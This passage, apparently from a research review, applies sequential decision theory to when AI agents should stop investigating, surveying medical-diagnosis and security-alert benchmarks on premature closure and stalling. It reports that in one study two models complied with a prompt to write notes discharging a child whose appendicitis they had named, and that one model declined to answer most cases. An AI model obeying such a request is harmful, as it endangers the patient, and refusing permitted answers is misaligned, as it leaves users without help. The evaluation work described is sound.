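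For an agent that is allowed to escalate 5% of benign alerts and miss 10% of attacks, the boundaries are 18 and 0.105. A hit in the example has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.05, or 8, so two hits in a row give a combined ratio of 64, which is above the upper boundary, and the agent escalates. Five empty searches in a row give 0.100, which is below the lower boundary, and the agent dismisses the alert. It keeps searching while the ratio is between the boundaries. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average than this one, whichever of the two explanations is true.

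These boundaries don't account for how common attacks are or how much loss an error causes. The version in Coleman's lecture includes both, along with a loss c for each observation. In the terms used here, the lowest expected loss an agent can achieve at probability p is the smallest of three quantities: (1 − p)E if it escalates, pM if it dismisses, and c plus the expected loss after one more observation if it continues. This again gives two cutoffs, and the agent keeps searching while p is between them. As c increases, the cutoffs move closer together and the agent decides on less evidence.

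### When another search is worth its cost

The value of information from a query is the amount by which it is expected to reduce the loss. A query is worth making if that value outweighs its drawbacks, which include the computing it uses, the analyst's waiting time and any harm that the delay allows.

After three empty searches, dismissing an alert is already better than escalating it, but a fourth search may still be worthwhile. Among the 8,253 alerts that remain, it would expose about 43 of the 108 attacks. If a missed attack counts as much as 50 needless escalations, that saves 43.2 × 50 = 2,160. The search would also produce 407 needless escalations, so the net saving is 1,753, or 0.21 per alert. If a needless escalation takes ten minutes of an analyst's time, the fourth search is worthwhile as long as it takes less than about two minutes of that time. An agent that has to stop now can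 therefore use the threshold E/M to choose the better verdict, but it needs the value of information to decide whether to stop.

Delay matters more when the odds are high. An agent that is about to dismiss an alert was not going to interrupt the intruder anyway, so one more search postpones nothing useful. An agent that would otherwise escalate is giving the intruder more time. If each search takes a minute and a minute of copying adds 5 to the damage, then at a 5% probability of attack the delay alone costs 0.25 per search. (An agent that can cut the connection first avoids most of this cost, at the price of interrupting a possible backup.)

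Doctors face the same three options. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test makes sense only between the two, where its result can change what the doctor does.

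With the search from the example, and escalation in place of treatment, the thresholds are 0.25% and 3.1% if the search is free, and 0.75% and 2.7% if it costs 0.1. Both are far below one half because a missed incident counts as much worse than an unnecessary escalation. European cardiology guidelines from 2013, by contrast, recommended non-invasive tests for coronary disease when its probability was between 15% and 85%, reasoning that the tests were wrong about 15% of the time. Böttcher and Felder object that this leaves out the cost of testing and implicitly treats a missed case and an unnecessary treatment as equally bad. Owners who judge an agent only by the share of its verdicts that are correct also treat the two kinds of error as equally bad.

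The formula for a single test can mislead when several are available. At the 5% prior, no result of one search would change the decision to escalate, so an agent that evaluates only its next search would escalate without searching. But a plan of up to three searches, with escalation on the first hit, lowers the total loss on the 10,000 alerts from 9,500 to about 6,755. This saves 0.27 per alert for an average of 2.8 searches, so the plan is worthwhile if each search adds less than about 0.1 to the loss.

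Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, found a related effect in medical literature reviews, where one study rarely settles a question but several might. Judging documents in batches generally gave better results than judging them one by one. They also tested their rules on patent searches, where a single earlier invention can decide the matter. In their most cautious setting, the one-by-one rule stopped after 3.4 documents on average and reached the right decision 89% of the time. A rival method, which continues until it can certify that it has found a target share of the relevant documents, read 2,148 and was always right, but the extra reading cost far more than the additional correct decisions were worth. This result depends heavily on the price of reading. The two methods would have been about equally worthwhile if documents had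 cost a hundredth as much to read and the stopping points had stayed the same.

The one-by-one rule's formula needs a correction before it is applied to alerts. It multiplies the value of perfect information by the overall chance that the next document is decisive. When the agent currently favors dismissal, both quantities already include the probability of an attack, so the formula counts that probability twice. Suppose an alert has a 1% probability of being an attack, catching an attack saves 50, and a search would expose 40% of attacks with no false hits. The search saves an average of 0.01 × 0.4 × 50 = 0.2, but the formula puts its value at 0.002. An agent using the formula would therefore stop searching much too early when attacks are rare.

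The value of another query also depends on what is left to find. *GraphEcho* (2026), a study of agents that gather evidence from linked sources, includes two situations in which the agent has found one source for a claim and one against it. In one, no other sources remain and "mixed" is the right verdict, while in the other, four more supporting sources remain unread. A stopping rule based only on the balance of evidence so far would give the same result in both situations.

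### Premature closure and stalling defined

An agent closes a case prematurely if continuing, or giving the other verdict, would have had a lower expected loss than the verdict it gave. This happens if it dismisses an alert while the odds exceed E/M, or if it stops while some available query, or series of queries, would reduce the expected loss by more than it adds. An agent stalls if it makes another query when stopping would have had a lower expected loss. Language models with 7–8 billion parameters did something similar in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), where they kept querying after correctly judging the results useless.

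The probabilities in these definitions are those the evidence supports. If testers used the agent's own confidence instead, an agent that was certain of its first guess would never count as closing a case prematurely.

Stopping early can be correct. Suppose attacks cause only 0.1% of one kind of alert. One hit would raise the odds of an attack from 0.001 to 0.008, still below the 0.02 threshold, so no single search could change the verdict. Two hits would change it, but they are so unlikely that planning to look for them reduces the expected loss by only about 0.005 per alert. Unless searches take almost no resources, the agent should dismiss the alert without searching.

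A correct verdict can also be premature. If the agent in the main example dismisses every alert after one empty search, it is right about 97% of the time, but the attacks it misses cost 15,000, while escalating the same alerts would have cost 9,025. In the version with the shared blind spot, an agent that has searched the one log three times should search somewhere else or escalate, because dismissing the alert would be wrong and searching that log again would only delay the decision.

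### Where the numbers run out

The calculation requires likelihoods that an agent rarely has. If an empty search has a probability of 0.75 under attack instead of 0.6, three empty searches leave the odds at 0.0259, and the agent needs five to dismiss the case. Owners can estimate these likelihoods by running searches on past incidents, but they may have few real attacks to learn from. Stone and colleagues, who also had little data, capped sensor estimates from manufacturers and operators at 90% because such estimates tend to be optimistic. They also couldn't explain why aircraft had found no debris for almost six days, so they assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. An agent could similarly discount its own searches to allow for a misspelled username or a log that stopped recording. It should discount them further wherever an attacker could have altered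 the telemetry, since a deleted record makes an empty search more probable under attack.

A cause missing from the list is a more serious problem. Bayes' rule divides the probability among the listed causes, even if all of them are wrong. Suppose an agent considers two equally likely causes of an outage, a bad software release and a surge in traffic. It then finds an error message that had a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.0001 under the second. The rule gives the release a probability of 91%, although the message was unlikely under either cause.

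The statistician George Barnard proposed completing the list with a "something else" hypothesis, in remarks reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2014). He thought this would work if one could believe in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable. In the outage, if "something else" has a prior of 5% and makes the error message 10% likely, its probability rises to 91% after the message appears, and the probability of a bad release falls to 9%. But the 10% is a guess, because nobody knows how probable a message is under causes they haven't thought of.

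A rougher check needs no such guess. *How to specially process the special meta-hypothesis 'all-other-hypotheses'* quotes a suggestion to test whether every hypothesis is predicting the evidence worse than it should if it were true. If the leading explanation implies that such messages should appear once in a thousand outages, and three have appeared in this one, the agent should look for a new explanation before choosing from the old list. Without help, people are bad at noticing that a list of explanations is incomplete. In *Fault trees: sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, participants judging charts that sorted a system's possible failures into categories were "quite insensitive" to what the charts left out.

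Odds of one cause against another also assume that only one of them is true. A backup and a theft can happen on the same night, and confirming the backup then does little to rule out the theft. An outage may also require several faults at once. Engineers use the term minimal cut set for a set of faults that is just enough to bring a system down. The University of Nottingham's *Fault Tree Analysis* slides include a system that fails if components B and D fail together, or if A, B and C do. An agent that tests one component at a time could find that no single fault explains the outage and have no explanation left. In principle it could list every combination, but 20 components have 190 possible pairs of faults and more than a million combinations in all, so it has to choose which ones to consider before it can calculate anything.

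## Language models diagnosing patients step by step

Medical cases are useful for testing when a model stops investigating, because doctors have already established the diagnosis. A tester can hold back the findings, release each one when the model requests it, and record which findings the model had when it stopped. If a model that misdiagnosed a case this way gets it right when shown all the findings at once, it had the medical knowledge, and the error came from how it searched or when it stopped. Studies of doctors have rarely separated missing knowledge from faulty process this clearly.

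*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces VivaBench, a test of step-by-step diagnosis built from about a thousand published case reports. A model questions and examines a simulated patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, orders tests, and then gives a final diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six models tested. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 35% of cases when it had to gather the findings itself and in 69% when it received them all at the start.

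One patient was a 28-year-old man with sudden, severe pain in the upper abdomen that spread to his back. After questions and an examination, the model gave acute pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) a confidence of 0.7, a peptic ulcer 0.2 and gastritis 0.1. It planned blood tests and an ultrasound but ordered only the blood tests. They showed very high levels of two pancreatic enzymes, and the model made acute pancreatitis its final diagnosis with a confidence of 1.0.

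The man did have pancreatitis, but an ulcer had caused it by blocking the duct that drains the pancreas. The model never looked for a cause, an error called search satisficing. It resembles reporting a slow payment service without finding the full disk that is slowing it. The enzyme results also didn't rule out an ulcer, because a patient can have both conditions. Chiu and colleagues suggest that a routine test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers, could have revealed the ulcer.

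In another case, the model gave too much weight to a clear scan. It correctly suspected a stroke in the brainstem and noted that an MRI would be ideal, but it ordered a CT scan, which detects only about 41% of strokes in that region. The CT showed no new stroke, and the model settled on a brief interruption of blood flow instead. Even if CT scans never gave false alarms, a clear one should have lowered the odds of a stroke only to 0.59 times their previous value, about the same effect as one empty search in the earlier alert-triage example.

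Chiu and colleagues had a language model sort the failures by cause. It attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to premature closure and 90 to inadequate investigation. These counts cover only wrong diagnoses, so they have the same hindsight problem as reviews of doctors' errors.

### Thirty-two models and twenty blood cancer cases

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, called OncoRounds, in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They gave 32 models the same 20 complex cases, nearly all of them blood cancers. A hematologist wrote the cases from scratch so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each case has three rounds: an outpatient visit, a hospital work-up, and a final round, when genetic results and the full treatment history become available. On each turn, a model either requests one item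 or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall, and the average was 56%. Models obtained about 57% of the available items in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where they made fewer than two requests on average. Models that obtained a larger share of the data scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is that they fail to seek information, and that their dominant errors are search satisficing, anchoring and premature closure.

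The drop in requests is good evidence that models left relevant data unread, since the third round's answers depended on genetic details. The correlation is harder to interpret because it compares different models. A more capable model may both request more and analyze the results better, in which case making a weaker model request more would achieve little. The number of requests alone doesn't determine the score, since GLM 4.7 made more requests per round than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (5.6 versus 4.3) but scored lower (50% versus 65%). OncoRounds also ended a case after too many invalid requests, which may have led some models to request less.

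The evidence for anchoring is hard to interpret because later rounds required more specific answers. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the last round. But of the 307 that started out fully right, 156 (50.8%) also ended up less than fully right, mostly because of the added detail required. In one case, 29 models received full marks in the first round for "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder. By the third round the correct answer was leukemia, and full marks required its subtype, genetic pattern and risk class. Twenty-six of the 29 fell short, typically after correctly changing the diagnosis to leukemia. In another case the expected answer hardly changed, and all 30 models that began with it kept it. Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17% to 12% over the three rounds.

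The models' written reasoning contains clearer examples of anchoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 initially suspected that a lump on a 70-year-old man's ankle was Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. The man was taking two drugs that prevent infections in people with weak immune systems. The model inferred that he had HIV and favored Kaposi sarcoma for the rest of the round. He was actually taking the drugs because of a transplant, and his lymphoma had returned.

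Such errors appeared in 89 of 1,008 reasoning traces (8.8%), so the "dominant" errors are the most common labels in a small set. The low figure doesn't show that early closure was rare, because the labels excluded incomplete work-ups. A model can justify a diagnosis well without mentioning a test it never requested, and 91% of the traces met the threshold for high quality on a rubric for clinical reasoning. Someone who reads an agent's reasoning without checking its searches could easily miss a premature closure.

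Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, also labeled the reasoning errors. GPT-5 Mini, which performed best in the first two rounds, also graded the answers. Its grades agreed fairly closely with a hematologist's (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but it could still have given higher grades to answers like its own.

### Stopping too soon or asking for the wrong things

An experiment that changes when a model stops gives better evidence about causes than a correlation does. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) divided each of 1,050 cases into about 26 findings and revealed them one at a time. After each finding, a model could wait or make a final choice from ten diagnoses. Three other models had each marked the point where the findings ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three chose the same point.

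Feng and colleagues then reran the cases in which a model had answered before that point, changing every early answer to "wait" until the model reached it. Accuracy on these cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points in all nine models. Stopping early had therefore caused many of the errors. A real agent couldn't use this method, because it requires knowing in advance when the evidence will be sufficient. The test also didn't penalize waiting, whereas delay can do harm in a hospital or a security team.

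Letting seven models reason at length before each decision made them answer early more often, in 94% to 99.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 25% to 97%, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 71% to 29%. Longer reasoning adds no new findings about the patient, so it could have helped only by making a model notice what was missing. Six of the seven models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so other models may respond differently.

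Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem of often failing to answer. It never answered in 60% of cases and answered early in only 11%, and its accuracy was 34%. A test that counted only early answers would have ranked it very highly. *VeriDx* (2026) describes another way of failing to reach a conclusion, in which models kept adding possible diagnoses and didn't narrow the list when new evidence arrived.

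The timing of the question matters too. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 1,035 cases piece by piece. When the question came first, more than 55% of the answers came within the first two turns, although the models had instructions to wait for enough information. Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an early answer. On one set of 600 cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were 77% accurate when the question came first, and its answers were 95% accurate when the question came last.

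GPT-5-mini could also revise its early answers as more findings arrived, and its final answers were again 95% accurate. An early answer did little lasting harm because the case stayed open. A triage agent faces a harder test because its task from the start is to decide whether the alert is benign, and a dismissal usually ends the investigation.

Models may also fail because they ask for the wrong information, however long they continue. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, tested this by fixing the number of requests, so that a model couldn't stop early. The test used 181 cases that the model had diagnosed correctly when given all the facts. After making three requests, the model diagnosed 33% of them correctly. The same model then saw each complete case, without the diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts. A fresh run of the model, given the top three facts, diagnosed 74% correctly.

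Part of this gap arose because a quarter of the model's requests repeated something it already knew and others found nothing, so three requests yielded about two new facts on average. But when Ling gave the hindsight version the same number of facts, it was still right in 63% of cases. The hindsight version had seen which results were abnormal, so this isn't a fair target for a model that has to choose its tests in advance. A further experiment on fewer cases avoids that problem. Adding the most useful missing fact to a case the model had got wrong corrected the diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than adding another fact from the same case.

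Some of the poor scores in OncoRounds and VivaBench may therefore reflect models choosing tests poorly rather than stopping early, and these problems need different remedies. Making a model continue helps if useful evidence is likely to arrive, but in Ling's experiment even twelve requests raised accuracy only to 53%.

### When none of the answers is right

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested whether models would decline to answer when they should. They took multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections, removed the correct option from half of the questions, and told the models they could abstain. They also used 861 open-ended health questions and 191 queries that physicians had designed to provoke unsafe answers.

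They ran each test with an ordinary prompt and with a safety prompt. For the exam questions, the safety prompt told models to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct. For the other tests, it told them to recommend immediate care in possible emergencies and to express uncertainty instead of speculating. The table gives the average rate of inappropriate answers across five models, with the range in brackets.

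| Test | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions without the correct option | 70% (53–82%) | 48% (29–66%) |
| Open-ended health questions | 30% (21–45%) | 23% (16–38%) |
| Queries designed to provoke unsafe answers | 78% (59–91%) | 65% (51–82%) |

The safety prompt helped every model on every test, although general warnings about bias had done little for medical students. On exam questions that still had a correct option, the prompt reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point for four of the five models. Grok 3, the fifth, improved the most at abstaining but also lost more accuracy. Even with the prompt, models chose a wrong option on almost half of the unanswerable questions.

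Choosing a wrong option in an exam is a slightly different mistake from the one the insurance company's agent made. The patient descriptions contained all the evidence, but the models had to notice that the list of answers was incomplete, which is the problem Barnard's "something else" hypothesis addresses. Exam questions normally have a correct option, so the format also encourages guessing, and a model might choose the closest option with little confidence in it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes this from overconfidence in a wrong diagnosis. The rate of wrong choices alone isn't enough to tell which of the two happened.

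The open-ended questions more closely resemble a real shortage of evidence. The five models answered prematurely in 73–96% of cases when a question was vague and appeared low-risk, but in only 5–36% when it was vague and potentially urgent. Handler and colleagues infer that models respond to signs of danger but overlook missing information when a case seems harmless. This would be a serious weakness in a security agent, since intruders try to look harmless.

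However, the researchers scored the two groups by different rules. A model failed a low-risk question if it answered without asking for more information, but it failed an urgent one if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. A model that never asked questions but sent everyone with alarming symptoms to a hospital would fail the low-risk questions and pass the urgent ones. Some of the failures also seem minor. When a patient described unexplained hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes, gave interim advice and recommended follow-up care. It could have asked for more details, but it hadn't settled on one explanation.

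The queries designed to provoke unsafe answers partly measure obedience. One described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along, and in some responses the model correctly named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis but still documented the discharge.

The exam questions needed no judge, but the other results depend on labels from GPT-5.4, which was also one of the five models. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly agreed with it (0.69 on the same kind of scale as before). Agreement between two models doesn't show that doctors would apply the labels the same way.

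A model's readiness to answer also varied with the test. Claude Opus 4.7 chose a wrong exam option more often than the other four models, but it had the lowest failure rate on the provocative queries. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, was the model that never answered 60% of the cases in Feng and colleagues' experiment. A model's rate of premature closure on one test is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another task, such as triaging alerts.

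### Newer models

More recent models are better at naming the disease, but they still skip parts of the investigation. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians, with a simulated patient and a set of clinical tools. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly, and GPT-6 Astra diagnosed 87.4%. Each case also required the model to ask certain questions and take certain actions. Claude Opus 5 did best overall, but it gave the right diagnosis and met all the other requirements in only 29.4% of cases.

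The models fell short mainly on the required actions. Claude Opus 5 covered 90% of the required questions on average but completed every required action in only 44% of cases. GPT-6 Astra diagnosed more accurately than the older GPT-5.4 but completed every required action in fewer cases (39% versus 53%). The step limit seems to explain little of this shortfall. Removing it on a sample of 50 cases raised the number of fully successful cases from 14 to 18 for GPT-6 Astra and from 17 to 19 for Claude Opus 5.

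These omissions don't prove that the diagnoses were premature. The tools include referrals and prescriptions as well as tests, and a clinician may require a test for safety even when the diagnosis is well supported. To find out whether a diagnosis was grounded, a tester would need to check whether the evidence the model skipped could have changed it.

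## How security agents dismiss real attacks

The most detailed evidence of how security agents dismiss real attacks comes from ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues built in 2026. An agent gets one alert and access to a company's logs, and must decide what to look up and when to stop. The test covered five common strategies, and even the best dismissed 40.4% of the alerts caused by real attacks.

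### A replayed company network

The logs come from a public research dataset that records a company network under attack. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of them in their original order through a SIEM, which raised alerts as it would on a live network. During those days an intruder searched for hidden directories on a web server, scanned a WordPress site for weaknesses, probed other services and gained higher privileges on a machine. The dataset labels the events that belong to the attack, and an alert counts as attack-related if it matches one of them. The agents never saw these labels.

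The test used a sample of 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were benign. To investigate an alert, an agent could list other alerts by rule, machine and time, search for everything involving an address or username, count alerts over a period, look for spikes or rare combinations, and look up which machine an identifier referred to. It then had to escalate or dismiss the alert and give a reason.

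All five strategies ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, and investigated every alert once.

| Strategy | How it reaches a verdict | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and answers in one pass | 3 | 40% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 5 | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 15 | 54% |
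| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its verdict | 7 | 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 10 | 70% |

Average use stayed below the limit for every strategy, so the agents often had searches left when they stopped.

Using more computation did not help. Direct-Prompt used the fewest tokens (word fragments), about 5,000 per alert, and missed the fewest attacks. Self-Consistency used 28,000 per alert and missed 31 more attacks than Direct-Prompt. Voting can cause misses, since two runs that find nothing outvote one that finds the attack. Chain-of-Verification used the most tokens and missed the most attacks, partly because its self-review overturned correct escalations.

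### Empty searches as reassurance

The transcripts show that the agents dismissed attacks more often when their searches had found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. The reported rates work out to 69 misses among 70 attack alerts in the first group and 47 among 155 in the second. The pattern was nearly the same for Self-Refine (96.2% and 37.6%) and somewhat weaker for Direct-Prompt (80.0% and 27.6%).

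A search can easily find nothing new during a real attack. In a second replay, an agent investigated an alert about an intruder looking for hidden directories. It searched for the exact web address in the alert, but the intruder had tried that address only once, so the search returned only the original alert. A search for the machine making the requests would probably have revealed the intruder's other attempts.

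Empty results also seemed to count against an attack when other searches had found records. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. In this test, attacks apparently did not leave more records than benign activity where the agents looked, so empty results gave little reason for that decline. Across the five strategies, 211 of the 1,125 investigations of attack alerts (18.8%) found no records and ended in dismissal, as did 937 of the 5,110 investigations of benign alerts (18.3%). Finding nothing was about equally common in both groups, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

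The habit can still look successful. Of the 1,148 dismissals that followed a fruitless investigation, 937 (81.6%) were correct, but dismissing alerts at random would have worked just as well, since 82.0% of all alerts in the sample were benign. The habit would look even better on a live network where only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack. If investigations found nothing at the same rates, 99.9% of these dismissals would be correct, but the agents would still miss the same share of attacks.

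These figures show an association, and the cause could partly run the other way. An agent that already considers an alert harmless may choose its searches carelessly and find nothing. A comparison of two strategies gives some support to the explanation that empty results lead agents to dismiss attacks. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct retrieved records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often retrieved no records. A better test would replace a successful search result with an empty one and keep everything else the same.

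Empty searches explain only some of the missed attacks. Of the 602 attack alerts missed across the five strategies, 391 came after a search had returned records. In those cases, the agent either misjudged the records or needed different ones. If ReAct had dismissed the 70 cases where its searches found nothing at the same rate as the others, it would still have missed about 68 attack alerts instead of 116.

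### Less evidence before dismissal

Dismissal is the riskier verdict, but the agents made roughly the same number of searches before dismissing as before escalating. In four of the five strategies, fewer searches returned records before a dismissal, while Direct-Prompt showed no difference. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. The averages were 1.68 and 2.55 for Chain-of-Verification, and 2.84 and 3.66 for Self-Consistency, whose counts are totals across three runs.

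Part of this gap may come from the alerts rather than the agents' standards. Most dismissed alerts were benign, and a routine login may have fewer related records to find. A suspicious record also gives an agent a reason to look for more. But neither explanation would justify closing cases after an average of less than one successful search, unless the alerts themselves contained good evidence that they were harmless.

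The agents could have caught most of the attacks they missed. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five strategies, although the best single strategy escalated only 134. All five agreed on escalating just 32. Each strategy investigated each alert only once, so some of this disagreement may be chance. But the strategies all used the same model and the same searches, so the model was capable of recognizing most of these attacks. Only three attack alerts had a log line identical to a benign one apart from its time and process number, so indistinguishable logs explain very few of the misses.

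### A benchmark that two rules nearly solve

The attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH are much less varied than one would expect from their number. Each alert includes the name of the detection rule that raised it, and the sample breaks down by rule as follows.

| Detection rule | Attack alerts | Benign alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server returned an error in the 400 range | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated errors of this kind from one source | 33 | 0 |
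| Successful email login | 0 | 433 |
| Generic intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| Virus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

Two rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. A program that escalated alerts from those two rules and dismissed everything else, without searching, would miss 2.2% of the attack alerts and raise no false alarms. Every agent in the study did worse, including AIDA, a multi-agent design that Tsegai and colleagues developed in response to these failures, which missed 3.1%.

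The agents couldn't know this, because they saw one alert at a time and had no labels to learn from. On most networks, errors in the 400 range often just mean a broken link, so an agent has good reason to want more evidence. But the pattern makes the scores hard to interpret, because a high score could come from investigating well or from a readiness to escalate web errors. An agent trained on these labels could learn the pattern and get nearly everything right without investigating.

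The test also can't show what share of intrusions an agent would let through. The 40.4% is a share of alerts, and almost all of those alerts came from one intruder's scanning. Even Chain-of-Verification, the worst strategy, escalated 67 of them, and an analyst who opened any of those 67 might have discovered the whole campaign.

The findings about behavior are more reliable than the scores. Nearly all the attack alerts were of two similar kinds, while the search results varied much more, so differences between alerts are less likely to explain why an agent dismissed some and escalated others. That similarity also limits how far the result applies. An agent may not dismiss an alert as readily when it reports a stolen password instead of a web error. Empty searches changed the dismissal rate for benign alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points, but this comparison is weak because the agents dismissed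 nearly all benign alerts anyway, and those alerts came from other rules.

GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models. Even with GPT-4.1, the tendency to dismiss real attacks seems to depend on instructions. On a sample of 300 alerts, a single agent caught 50 of 54 attacks when it was told in its prompt that finding no related events does not make an alert benign. The prompt also included a hint that fits this benchmark unusually well, that a scan may leave no sign except the alert itself.

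### Newer models with the evidence in hand

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides the best evidence on a current model. Canale tested Google's Gemini 4 on a simulated company modeled on Google's published infrastructure. The simulation includes 26 types of attack, along with legitimate activity that resembles them, such as engineers responding to an outage. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts. Gemini 4 then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and information about the people, devices and services involved. A verdict of "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

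Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. It was given that evidence directly, so failed searches can't explain the closures. It also never cited an event it hadn't been given. It seems to have read the events correctly and judged them harmless. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and older model, closed 31 of the 59. When it ran without the reference tables that linked devices to owners and services to their roles, the share of all attacks with at least one alert not closed fell from 30% to 21%.

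When Gemini 4 could search for more evidence, it closed about the same share of attack alerts (18 of 46) but left fewer attacks without any alert (9 of 39 instead of 12). It also produced more false alarms, 9.3 a day instead of 3.3. Both figures were well below the 32.7 a day that analysts would have received without the model, so a company might accept such an agent without noticing the attacks it missed.

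Canale counted lost attacks, meaning those with no alert that reached an analyst, separately from closed alerts, and the two counts can differ widely. In three further runs, a better detection stage sent most attacks straight to analysts and left 25 for Gemini 4 to judge. The model closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but every one of those attacks had another alert that reached an analyst. In three fresh runs, it lost 4 of 23 attacks. Canale wrote the simulator, designed the system under test, and ran Gemini 4 at a low reasoning effort, so these rates may not apply to other networks or settings.

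Other models did much better when given the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave agents 135 alerts, each with a recording of the relevant network traffic. GPT-5 missed 3 of the 55 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 80 benign alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one attack and escalated seven benign alerts. The choice of test cases probably explains much of the contrast with Canale's results. Many of these attacks were noisy, such as password guessing and attempts to overload a server, and some of the benign traffic was ordinary audio and video, whereas Canale's benign activity was meant to look suspicious.

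### What the other tests can detect

A test can reveal an early dismissal only if it lets the agent gather its own evidence and call the alert benign. Most security benchmarks don't allow both. Jajodia and colleagues' alerts come with the evidence attached. The CyberSOCEval benchmark has the same limitation. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), it consists mostly of multiple-choice questions that don't require a model to extract evidence from raw logs.

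*ExCyTIn-Bench*, by Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), does require agents to search. They query 57 tables of security logs to answer questions about eight simulated attacks. Microsoft researchers helped build the benchmark, and it uses a Microsoft demonstration network. With partial credit for intermediate findings, GPT-4.1 scored 0.338 out of 1, GPT-5.1 scored 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606. The newer models were considerably better than GPT-4.1 at finding evidence, so ALERT-BENCH probably overstates how often current agents' searches fail.

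But every question in that test presumes an attack, so "nothing happened" is never the answer. This may change how an agent treats an empty result. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-4o rewrote its query whenever it got an error or found nothing, because the question implied there was something to find. A triage agent has no such assurance and can take the same empty result as its answer. When there was a definite fact to find, scores also rose sharply as the step limit increased from 5 to 15, then leveled off.

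A second part of the study by Jajodia and colleagues suggests that GPT-5 is more persistent than GPT-4o. They asked 229 questions about 25 real or realistic incidents and recorded how each model failed. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions, typically after four or five unsuccessful attempts, while GPT-5 gave up on 0.44%. GPT-5 ran out of turns more often, on 3.9% of questions compared with 0.4%, so stalling replaced a little of the early quitting. Giving up is less misleading than a confident wrong answer, which is the closest equivalent to premature closure here. Confident wrong answers fell only from 19.2% with GPT-4o to 14.9% with GPT-5.

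The *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives models between 75,000 and 135,000 log records, with no alert, and asks them to find the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of those events on average. The test comes from Simbian (Williams, 2026, *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*), and security vendors have an interest in showing that off-the-shelf models fall short. Because the models have no alert to dismiss, the test measures missed evidence, which could result from stopping early, searching badly or not recognizing what the search returned.

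Amazon's *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark most similar to ALERT-BENCH. It replays incidents in cloud accounts and scores an agent's verdict separately from the facts it discovers beyond the alert. Amazon's own agent, running on an unnamed model, missed 14 of 475 attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of benign alerts. For attacks that ran malicious files, it escalated 96.3% of cases but found 18.0% of the facts that required a search. The logs recorded little of what happened inside the machines, so the agent seems to have escalated on little evidence. This is safer than dismissing a real attack, but it means that some correct verdicts were poorly supported.

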